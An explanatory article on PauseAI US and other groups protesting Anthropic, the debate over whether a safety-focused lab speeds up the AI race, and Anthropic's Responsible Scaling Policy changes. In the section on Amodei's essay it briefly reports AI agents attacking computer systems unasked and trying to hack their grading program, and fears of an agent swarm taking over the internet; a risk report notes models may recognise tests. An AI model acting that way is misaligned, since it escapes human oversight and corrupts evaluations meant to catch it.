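# PauseAI US protests against Anthropic and its reputation for safety

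## PauseAI US, Anthropic and the record of protests

PauseAI US is an American advocacy group that campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models and work on stronger ones. Holly Elmore founded and leads the group. It treats Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, as a main target because of Anthropic's reputation as the careful one among the large AI developers. Elmore thinks this reputation makes a dangerous AI race look responsible. Anthropic and its defenders answer that the race would continue without the company, and that it is better to have a cautious developer at the front than to leave that position to others.

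Protests outside Anthropic's offices are the most visible part of this dispute. Groups other than PauseAI US organised most of them, often with demands that PauseAI US does not share. The groups have similar names, so it is easy to credit the wrong one.

### PauseAI US

Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, where she also spent 2014 to 2020 organising for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. She then studied wild animal welfare at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Her group, PauseAI US, has a similar name to PauseAI, the international movement that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in May 2023. Goldman (2026) noted in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the two are separate organisations. PauseAI has disendorsed the American group.

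In a fundraising appeal from late 2024, PauseAI US (2024) gave its goal as a treaty but said most of the benefit would come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies that voters and politicians treat as respectable, so that milder safety measures became easier to pass. Its argument to the public was that nobody knows how to build powerful AI safely, so developers should wait until somebody does. The group thought this was easier to understand than talk of technical solutions, which give people outside the field nothing to do.

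PauseAI US's programme combined protest and lobbying. It planned a protest every quarter and leafleting every month, partly because it expected the public to ask why nobody was in the streets if AI companies were doing something so dangerous. Felix De Simone, the organising director, lobbied in Washington. He had spoken to 16 congressional offices since August 2024 and meant to reach more than 50 others within six months. He told them that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, would be a doomsday device whoever built it first, and so was not worth racing China to build. To show that a treaty could work, he cited nuclear non-proliferation agreements and ways to check compliance, such as tracking AI chips and detecting large training runs.

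Three staff and some volunteers did all this on a budget of a little under $300,000 a year, including $260,000 for salaries. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker active in AI safety, had given the group nothing in its main round, and the group had only enough money to last until the end of 2024. It appealed for $150,000 to last until the middle of 2025, and one supporter gave $90,000. Commenters under the appeal pointed out that Jaan Tallinn, who finances the fund, has invested in Anthropic. They disagreed about whether this affected the grants, and one wrote that Tallinn generally does not vote on them.

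### Anthropic

Former staff of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, founded Anthropic as a rival in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, now its chief executive. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, meaning its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its reputation for safety rests partly on its origins and partly on its published research and commitments. The best known of these is the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy from 2023 that sets out which safeguards its models need as they grow more capable.

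Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) gave the offer price as $83 a share, and *Photos* (Malen, 2026) put the size of the listing at $1.5 trillion. According to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026), the paperwork had warned investors that advanced AI might act without human direction and, without adequate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Protesters read this warning as an admission that the company should not be doing the work at all, though one can also read it as candour about a real danger.

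### The split with Stop AI, and what each group demands

Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner were active in PauseAI before they launched their own group, Stop AI, in 2024. They wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, which Elmore rejected. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman. Stop AI later blockaded AI companies' offices, and police have arrested several of its members since 2024. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* covered the first of them to stand trial in San Francisco.

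Both groups profess nonviolence but differ on lawbreaking. Stop AI's commitment to nonviolence was tested in November 2025, when Kirchner disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of the group's leaders. OpenAI told staff to shelter in place because callers had told police that he was threatening to murder people at its offices. In April 2026, after a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack. The suspect had posted on PauseAI's public Discord server, which Elmore said was separate from her own group's organising channels.

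Stop AI also said that month that it had removed both founders in 2025. But Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* described Reichstadter as "currently affiliated" with the group, which makes his position less clear.

Stop AI's 2025 call to action, reproduced in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, demanded that the US government shut down OpenAI, close any other company building AGI (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) and permanently ban AGI development. If the government met this demand, Anthropic could not carry on its present business, however careful it became.

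PauseAI US makes a smaller demand, which it addresses to governments. It wants a treaty that would require all developers to halt at the same time, until people know how to continue safely. Anthropic could lobby for such a treaty but could not enact one itself.

A third group, Stop the AI Race, asks the companies for a conditional pause. SFist (2026) reported that its one demand is for each chief executive to promise publicly to halt frontier development "if every other lab does the same." A chief executive can make this promise without losing ground to rivals, because it takes effect only when they all stop too. Michaël Trazzi, one of the organisers, hopes that the pause will become enforceable once every company has agreed. That depends largely on who decides whether the others have really stopped. The plan includes independent auditors, though SFist remarked that the organisers had not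 been explicit about what they wanted a pause to accomplish.

The three demands are partly compatible. A set of conditional promises might make a treaty easier to negotiate, and someone who wants a ban can march for a pause as a first step, as members of Stop AI have done. But a promise from Amodei that fully met Stop the AI Race's demand would not give PauseAI US a treaty or Stop AI a ban.

### Protests at Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

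In its late 2024 appeal, PauseAI US invited readers to a protest at Anthropic on 22 November. It is unconfirmed whether the protest went ahead, how many people came or what they said. Elmore has also attacked the company in writing, most bluntly in an essay titled "Anthropic delenda est", Latin for "Anthropic must be destroyed".

There is little evidence of later protests by PauseAI US at Anthropic. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a news report on the scare over Kirchner, mentioned that people from Stop AI, No AGI and "Pause AI" had demonstrated outside several companies, including Anthropic, over the previous couple of years. "Pause AI" could refer to the American group or to PauseAI (international). In April 2026 Elmore was in Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. One would expect a group that wants a treaty to focus its effort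 there.

Reichstadter, by contrast, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters at 500 Howard Street in San Francisco in September 2025, calling on the company to stop its race towards more powerful AI. The strike lasted 30 days, according to Futurism. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who had become worried about AI only about three months earlier, joined him there and told The San Francisco Standard (2025) that she might begin her own strike. Elmore had already broken with Reichstadter, and there is no sign that her group was involved in the strike.

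Stop the AI Race held its first San Francisco march on 21 March 2026, after Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. The march started at Anthropic at noon and continued to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. On its event page, Stop The AI Race (2026) promised a nonviolent march and listed itself as the only presenter. It argued that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had taken the first step by saying in January that he was open to a conditional pause, and that Musk, Altman and Amodei should now follow. Campbell (2026) reported in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* that dozens of people were outside Anthropic. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history. Stop AI and Reichstadter took part.

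On 11 July the group returned with a coalition. Trazzi, in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, expected about 200 people from 13 groups. He did not name the groups, so PauseAI US may or may not have been one of them. The wording of the demand now covered China as well as the other major companies. The marchers met at OpenAI and walked to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, put their number in the hundreds. Trazzi passed on an estimate that half came from the AI safety world and half from groups such as opponents of data centres. The narrow demand seems to have helped unite them. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, wrote that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, and came because he admired the elegance of asking each company to stop only if the rest credibly did.

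By September, Amodei had publicly endorsed slowing down the race, as Barmann (2026) reported in *Tuesday Morning Topline* a few days before the group's next march, on the 17th. Trazzi wrote that both Amodei and Altman were now calling for government intervention but that the federal government had not responded. He therefore planned a march from OpenAI to Anthropic to City Hall to ask the mayor and the board of supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier development within San Francisco. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people, far fewer than in July. Trazzi had called the march at short notice for a weekday morning, which may explain some of the difference.

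More than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day the company went public. Many called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train their own successors with little human work. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September, was there (KQED, *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO*, 2026). Around noon, dozens of demonstrators sat or stood in the doorway. Private security could not persuade them to leave, and police came and made arrests at about 2:30 p.m. (The San Francisco Focal, *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day*, 2026). Pho saw at least four people in handcuffs, including Reichstadter. A police lieutenant said officers would give the four a ticket and a court date and then release them.

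Stop AI members were still holding signs at the building after the arrests. Their presence does not establish that Stop AI organised the whole rally, which also had speakers from universities and research groups. The San Francisco Focal quoted Jeffrey Ladish, director of the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, who wanted governments to ban the companies from developing technology that the companies themselves call a grave danger. Its account did not mention PauseAI US.

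KQED set the protesters' demand for a ban on recursive self-improvement beside Anthropic's published position that such self-improvement is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for." In that statement, Anthropic concedes the urgency but leaves the question of a ban open.

Hendrix found economic, climate and left-wing groups at the protest outside Nasdaq in New York that morning, including Stop Funding Billionaires, Climate Defiance, Sunrise NYC and New York Communities for Change. PauseAI US was not on his list. The groups mainly feared that an AI bubble would burst and wipe out people's pensions. They demanded a freeze on "reckless AI development" and no bailout for technology companies. One organiser said that Anthropic was a threat "pension fund-style" and that it might also be a threat in the killer-robot sense. Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests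 Reported at Anthropic's IPO*, reported that police arrested at least four people who tried to block the front door.

**The hunger strike of November and December 2026.** Four days after the listing, Elliot Callender, aged 22, began posting daily updates on a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that he was on his tenth day on 2 December. Several people had joined him in going without food on Thanksgiving. He set eight conditions and said he would stop if any one of them were met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that his demands include that Anthropic stop working on recursive self-improvement, stop training AI altogether, and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying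 for a treaty. PauseAI US also wants a treaty, but that does not show that it backed his strike.

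## Does a safety-focused lab speed up the race?

Holly Elmore's *Anthropic delenda est* answers people who ask why she attacks Anthropic when other AI companies seem worse. She argues that Anthropic does the same harm as its rivals and does further harm by making the race look responsible. The essay is undated, but it mentions Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over military use of Claude and was online by 25 June 2026, so she probably wrote it in the first half of that year. She had made parts of the argument in February, in an interview with the writer Robert Wright for the NonZero Newsletter (2026). One chapter of the recording is about how Amodei's "false dichotomies accelerate the AI race".

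Some of her charges rest on public documents, and others on private conversations or her reading of Amodei's motives. Some could be true even if others are false. For example, Anthropic could be speeding up the race even if everyone there means well.

### Elmore's charges

Elmore holds that nobody should build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public has consented. By that standard, Anthropic is as much in the wrong as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI, whatever its intentions. This moral judgement depends on Anthropic actually building towards such systems, which Amodei more or less confirms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI was starting to build the next generation of AI across the industry, including at Anthropic. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he said he believed AI could be built safely and that Anthropic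 would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Elmore objects to leaving that decision to the company.

She accuses Anthropic of safetywashing, or using talk of safety to make dangerous development look acceptable. She thinks many people will not oppose an industry unless all of it seems bad, so one company with a good reputation protects the others and makes it harder to regulate any of them. She offers no polling or other evidence that Anthropic's reputation has made people less willing to regulate AI. It may also make them more willing, because warnings from Anthropic are hard to dismiss as ignorance or hostility to technology. Protesters have already treated the company's own risk disclosures as an admission.

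Elmore also blames Anthropic's reasoning for drawing safety-minded people into capabilities work, which makes models more powerful. That reasoning, which she calls the empirical paradigm, is that the only way to study AI safety is to build advanced AI. Young effective altruists wanted careers in technical AI safety, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recommended above all others, and this argument let them help build Claude with a clear conscience.

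Anthropic did make an argument of this kind in its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*. It said that many serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, so researchers needed access to large models. It also admitted that safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. Amodei's account of hiring gives her charge some further support, since he says many recruits joined because of Anthropic's responsible practices. But nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have stayed out of capabilities work.

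Her accusation about China has much weaker support. She writes that Amodei planned to start a cold war between the US and China with himself as the winner, and that he had been pitching AI to recruits this way since his time at OpenAI. She links this to the "pivotal act", a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for using superintelligence to stop anyone else from building it. She believes Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, intend to carry one out after winning the favour of US national security agencies. She cites no document for this, and qualifies part of it with "from what I can tell".

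Amodei's published essays support a milder version. He gives rivalry with authoritarian states as a reason not to stop, and he wants to keep export controls on China, though he also wants the US to work with China on AI safety. The rivalry argument can speed up a race even if nobody plans world domination, because each country can point to the other's progress as its reason to continue.

Her last, strategic argument is that if campaigners attacked only xAI, OpenAI and DeepMind, and succeeded, Anthropic would be the only company left and would win the race because of them. She adds that the usual scandals, such as improper chatbots at X and Meta or doubts about Sam Altman's honesty, do not involve Anthropic, so only opposition to superintelligence itself can work against it. This is a good reason not to exempt Anthropic, but less clearly a reason to single it out, since the treaty that PauseAI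 US wants would bind every developer at once.

### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

Amodei argues that several companies and countries can build powerful AI, so one company's refusal would not prevent it. In the September essay he argued that holding back altogether would deny people the benefits of AI or leave the technology to "authoritarian powers", though he also thought it reckless to rush. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, in which case a delay would also lead to deaths. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

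Amodei also thinks developers can change the chance of an AI disaster. In his view, the danger depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A careful company can do better on all three with its own models, publish its methods for others to use, tell the public about the risks, and press for laws.

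Amodei calls the effect on other companies a "race to the top". When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure. He concludes that a safety-focused company could reduce the total risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist.

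The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this rests on a premise that Amodei asserts without argument. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) described the premise as the belief that good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If that is false, other companies could copy everything Anthropic does and the result would still be a disaster.

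### What would have happened without Anthropic

Amodei argues that a leading company can do more to get others to improve, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field." So the two sides agree that Anthropic speeds up AI development to some extent, but they disagree about how much, and about whether its influence on other companies makes up for it.

Anthropic's early supporters had some reason to expect that it would do little to speed up the race. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed after talking with Amodei that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and got a similar impression, that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only its second-best ones to avoid provoking rivals. These are recollections of private conversations, and some employees later said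 that Anthropic had never made an explicit commitment. Moskovitz and Branwen may have mistaken a description of Anthropic's strategy at the time for a promise.

Anthropic no longer holds back in this way. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus as an advance on the best models then available. Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race". In mid-November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 above OpenAI's newest model. The reassurance that Anthropic would follow at a safe distance is therefore no longer a reply to Elmore.

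It is much harder to estimate how much less advanced AI would be without Anthropic. The answer depends partly on what its staff would otherwise have done. If its researchers would have built models at OpenAI or Google, Anthropic mostly moved capabilities work from one company to another. If they would have gone into safety research elsewhere, or into politics, it added to the race. Similarly, investors might have given their money to a rival or put it into something other than AI. Competition also matters, because OpenAI has a reason to release a model sooner when a strong rival is about to release one. No one has measured any of these effects well enough to estimate the difference in months or years.

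The history gives some support to each side. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Anthropic had a public product, so Anthropic did not start the commercial race. But Amodei had co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that led to ChatGPT. The journalist Karen Hao reports that he pushed for GPT-3 to be as large as possible while some colleagues wanted to go more gradually. Hao also thinks neither Chinese companies nor OpenAI's American rivals would have spent on that scale without OpenAI's example. If she is right, powerful AI was less inevitable in 2019 than it seems now, and Anthropic's founders did a lot to make it inevitable. But their work at OpenAI does not show what difference Anthropic has made since.

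Elmore calls Anthropic's counterfactuals "selective" because they compare the company with a worse developer in its place and ignore what she thinks is the best option, which is for Anthropic to try to stop anyone from building superintelligence. She has also argued that an American pause would slow other countries even if they did not join it, because they would have no American frontier research to imitate and would take longer to reach the same insights alone. She compares Anthropic as it is with an Anthropic that used its money and standing to pursue a treaty. This comparison is fair, but a company that stopped building models would probably lose most of that money, and perhaps much of its standing with governments.

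The timing of the acceleration also matters. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes that even one or two extra years of safety research before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, Anthropic did little damage by speeding up AI development early on, but it would do a lot by speeding it up now, when it is in the lead. Elmore would dispute that the early acceleration did little damage, because extra years then would still have given governments time to negotiate and the public time to decide.

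Anthropic may not need to be in the lead to influence other companies. In a footnote to the November essay, Amodei says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice, and that this is a bad trade if even the best practice is still inadequate. To answer him, Amodei would have to show that the extra influence Anthropic gets from being first outweighs the time lost. Amodei's main evidence is that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does this, but says that at other times it does not.

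### Lobbying and political money

Elmore accuses Anthropic of lobbying against AI regulation while taking credit for weak statements in favour of it, but the public record is more mixed.

Elmore's example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and to drop a planned agency. After they amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill. Elmore is therefore right that Anthropic supported the bill only weakly, and only after pressing to soften it. She also says that its lobbyists appeared to say something completely different in private, but she names no lobbyist, meeting or document.

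Her essay does not mention SB 53, the California law that followed in 2025. Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom signed it. SB 53 is milder and mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, so the endorsement fits a pattern in which Anthropic supports transparency more readily than tougher controls.

She says Amodei "kind of opposed" federal preemption, a national law that would stop states from regulating AI, in a live interview but did not back this up with action. He did more than that in June 2025, when he published an article in The New York Times against a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which he called "far too blunt an instrument", according to *In 10 years, all bets are off*. He wanted a federal rule instead that would make developers publish how they test their models. Someone could read this as willingness to give up state laws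 in return for a modest federal one. By November 2026 he had taken a firmer line. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, he said that a federal bill should mainly set minimum standards, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. An opposing group, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to discourage such regulation, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Anthropic's gift is hard to reconcile with Elmore's claim that most of the company's private lobbying is the same as other companies'. It does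 not refute her, because a company can fund candidates who favour regulation and still try to weaken particular bills. The gift was also not made in support of a pause.

Other campaigners share her suspicion. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* describes AI companies changing their position on regulation to suit their audience. Its clearest examples are about OpenAI, which asked Congress for regulation in 2023 but by 2025 was warning that regulation would weaken America's advantage over China.

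### "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the conditional pause

Anthropic's public position on slowing down changed considerably during 2026. In January, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* criticised people who had called for extreme action on AI without the evidence to justify it. But he did not rule out much stronger action. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate* quoted his view that it would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

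In June, Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's research institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder, proposed that AI companies monitor one another much as countries monitor the spread of nuclear weapons. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quoted them as saying that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". According to a summary from Fudan University, they thought a pause would need leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, with effective verification, and that one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less. *Smart People Weigh in on Anthropic's AI Pause Proposal* (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson then clarified that the company was not calling for a pause, only for its main competitors to have systems that would allow one.

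Some people were cynical about the timing of the proposal, which came days after Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentioned an old accusation of "doom marketing", meaning that the company advertises its products by calling them dangerous.

Pressure from inside the companies grew over the summer. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei among the signatories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that leaders increasingly thought they might need to slow down, but that none could risk doing it alone. Anthropic did take at least one step by itself, which *Anthropic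 pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported at the start of September.

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his view. The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He had asked for this kind of evidence in January, which counts against the idea that he was only reacting to bad publicity, although Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in protest a few days before publication.

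The essay sets out three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.
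- The US and other democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic's rivals responded quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period. Altman matched Anthropic's promise of access for independent evaluators, in a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), and Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei. This is the best example so far of a race to the top, because a commitment by Anthropic drew a matching one from its chief rival within a day. However, neither company had yet agreed to limit its speed. Government support was also uncertain. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported President Trump's complaint that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. Karpf accepted that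 commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, especially under the guidance of the company that was winning.

Elmore and PauseAI US do not seem to have replied publicly to the essay. It gives Elmore part of what she wants, since Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now says that AI is moving too fast. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but these measures all assume that companies will keep building stronger models.

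In June, Anthropic described conditions under which a pause could work, but it has not promised to pause if others meet them. Its worry about falling behind cannot fully explain this, since a conditional promise avoids that problem. Amodei's other reasons are that he does not believe such a pause could happen and would not want one, given the benefits he expects from AI. He may also doubt that anyone could verify a pause in China.

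Elmore reports a different reason. She writes that someone told her Anthropic could not agree to a conditional pause because it would be "anti-competitive". She does not say who told her or when, so the claim cannot be checked, but it is plausible. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a lawyer might worry that a public offer to stop would look like an invitation to make such an agreement. Amodei's remark about legal difficulties suggests that the company takes the problem seriously. But Congress could remove this legal obstacle, and Anthropic could publicly ask it to.

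## The dispute over the Responsible Scaling Policy

For more than two years, Anthropic had a policy that could have required it to pause alone. It dropped that requirement in February 2026, and it has not promised to pause if its competitors do. Elmore treats the change as evidence that nobody should trust the company's promises. Anthropic's defenders think the old promise was badly designed and that its replacement will do more for safety.

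### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic issued the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. It mainly required Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards when a model reached a capability threshold, meaning a certain level of dangerous ability. Each set of safeguards belonged to an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it did not yet know what much stronger models would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

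For biological weapons, Anthropic had to test whether a model would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. The test had to allow for later improvements that would cost less than 1% as much as training the model. If the model reached the threshold, ASL-3 applied, and Anthropic had to store the model securely enough that non-state attackers would probably fail to steal it and even a government would find theft expensive. Experts also had to be unable to get seriously useful weapons advice out of the model after dozens of hours of trying. If Anthropic could not meet these conditions, it had to stop training stronger models, delay their release, or both.

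In practice, the tests were inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but that these tests did not show the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time the studies finished. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, including classifiers, separate systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Since Anthropic judged that it had met the standard, it did not have to pause.

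### The argument in 2023

Pause advocates objected that Anthropic chose the thresholds, ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the policy. Nobody outside the company could make it comply. Critics later pointed out that Meta had published no such policy and did not seem to have suffered for it, and they argued that public pressure was therefore a poor substitute for enforcement. They expected investors and suppliers of computing power to push any leading company to drop its promises once keeping them became expensive.

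Another objection was about the burden of proof. One critic wrote in 2023 that companies should have to show that scaling was safe before continuing, whereas the RSP let them continue until tests showed danger. The critic also worried that governments looking for something to announce would adopt the companies' terms and miss a chance to pass stronger rules.

Holden Karnofsky had worked on the idea of RSPs with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He was then at Open Philanthropy, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause at once, possibly for decades. But he thought campaigning for this might produce only a partial pause, with rules in some countries and not others, or a ban on large training runs that left other ways of improving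 AI untouched. Progress could then be even faster when the ban ended.

Karnofsky thought RSPs could win over people who did not share his fears. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can still agree that a company should stop if its tests find danger. Once enough people had accepted that some conditions would justify a pause, they could argue about which ones. He added that RSPs alone were not enough and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

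Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the case more strongly in an essay called "RSPs are pauses done right". When a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, for how long, or what would let it resume, Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. He conceded that the safeguards were insufficient to prevent an existential catastrophe. He was right that the policy contained an explicit promise to pause, with fairly detailed conditions for ASL-3. But Anthropic had not yet written the conditions for the more dangerous models that most worried pause advocates.

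METR's original proposal also included an exception that allowed a company to keep scaling if reckless competitors had made the situation unacceptably dangerous and the company had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to say openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. The second version of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

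### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the RSP as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. Anthropic now has one list of things it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

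Its main reason is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one paused while the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In its February announcement, it also blamed the ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of the higher safety levels. It cited a RAND report which found that protecting models against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have ensured compliance by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

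The risk of reckless competitors does not fully explain the change, since the old policy already had an exception for that case. The change gave Anthropic the freedom to pass a dangerous threshold first.

It replaced the old promise with three things, one of which is a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments", and the company grades its own progress towards them. One goal was to build a system at least as good as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined at finding ways round its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

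Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), listed as one limitation of its analysis that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed. The policy requires outside review whenever a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times.

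The third replacement is a set of promises that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
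- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match their safeguards or delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two promises do not apply if even one competitor near the frontier is careless. They also differ from a conditional pause, because a competitor's decision to stop would not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. Karnofsky thought the benefits and drawbacks of this part were both fairly small.

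### Karnofsky's defence and Mowshowitz's reply

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full time in January 2025, started pushing for the change a month later, and led the work on the new version. He argued that the old policy was already doing harm, even though it had never forced a pause. Staff knew that if they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic might have to pause. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. The higher levels also seemed to require protection against state hackers, which he thought Anthropic could achieve in time only by pausing, perhaps for years. He preferred ambitious but achievable goals, and gave the example of a runner who does better by chasing a personal record than a world record.

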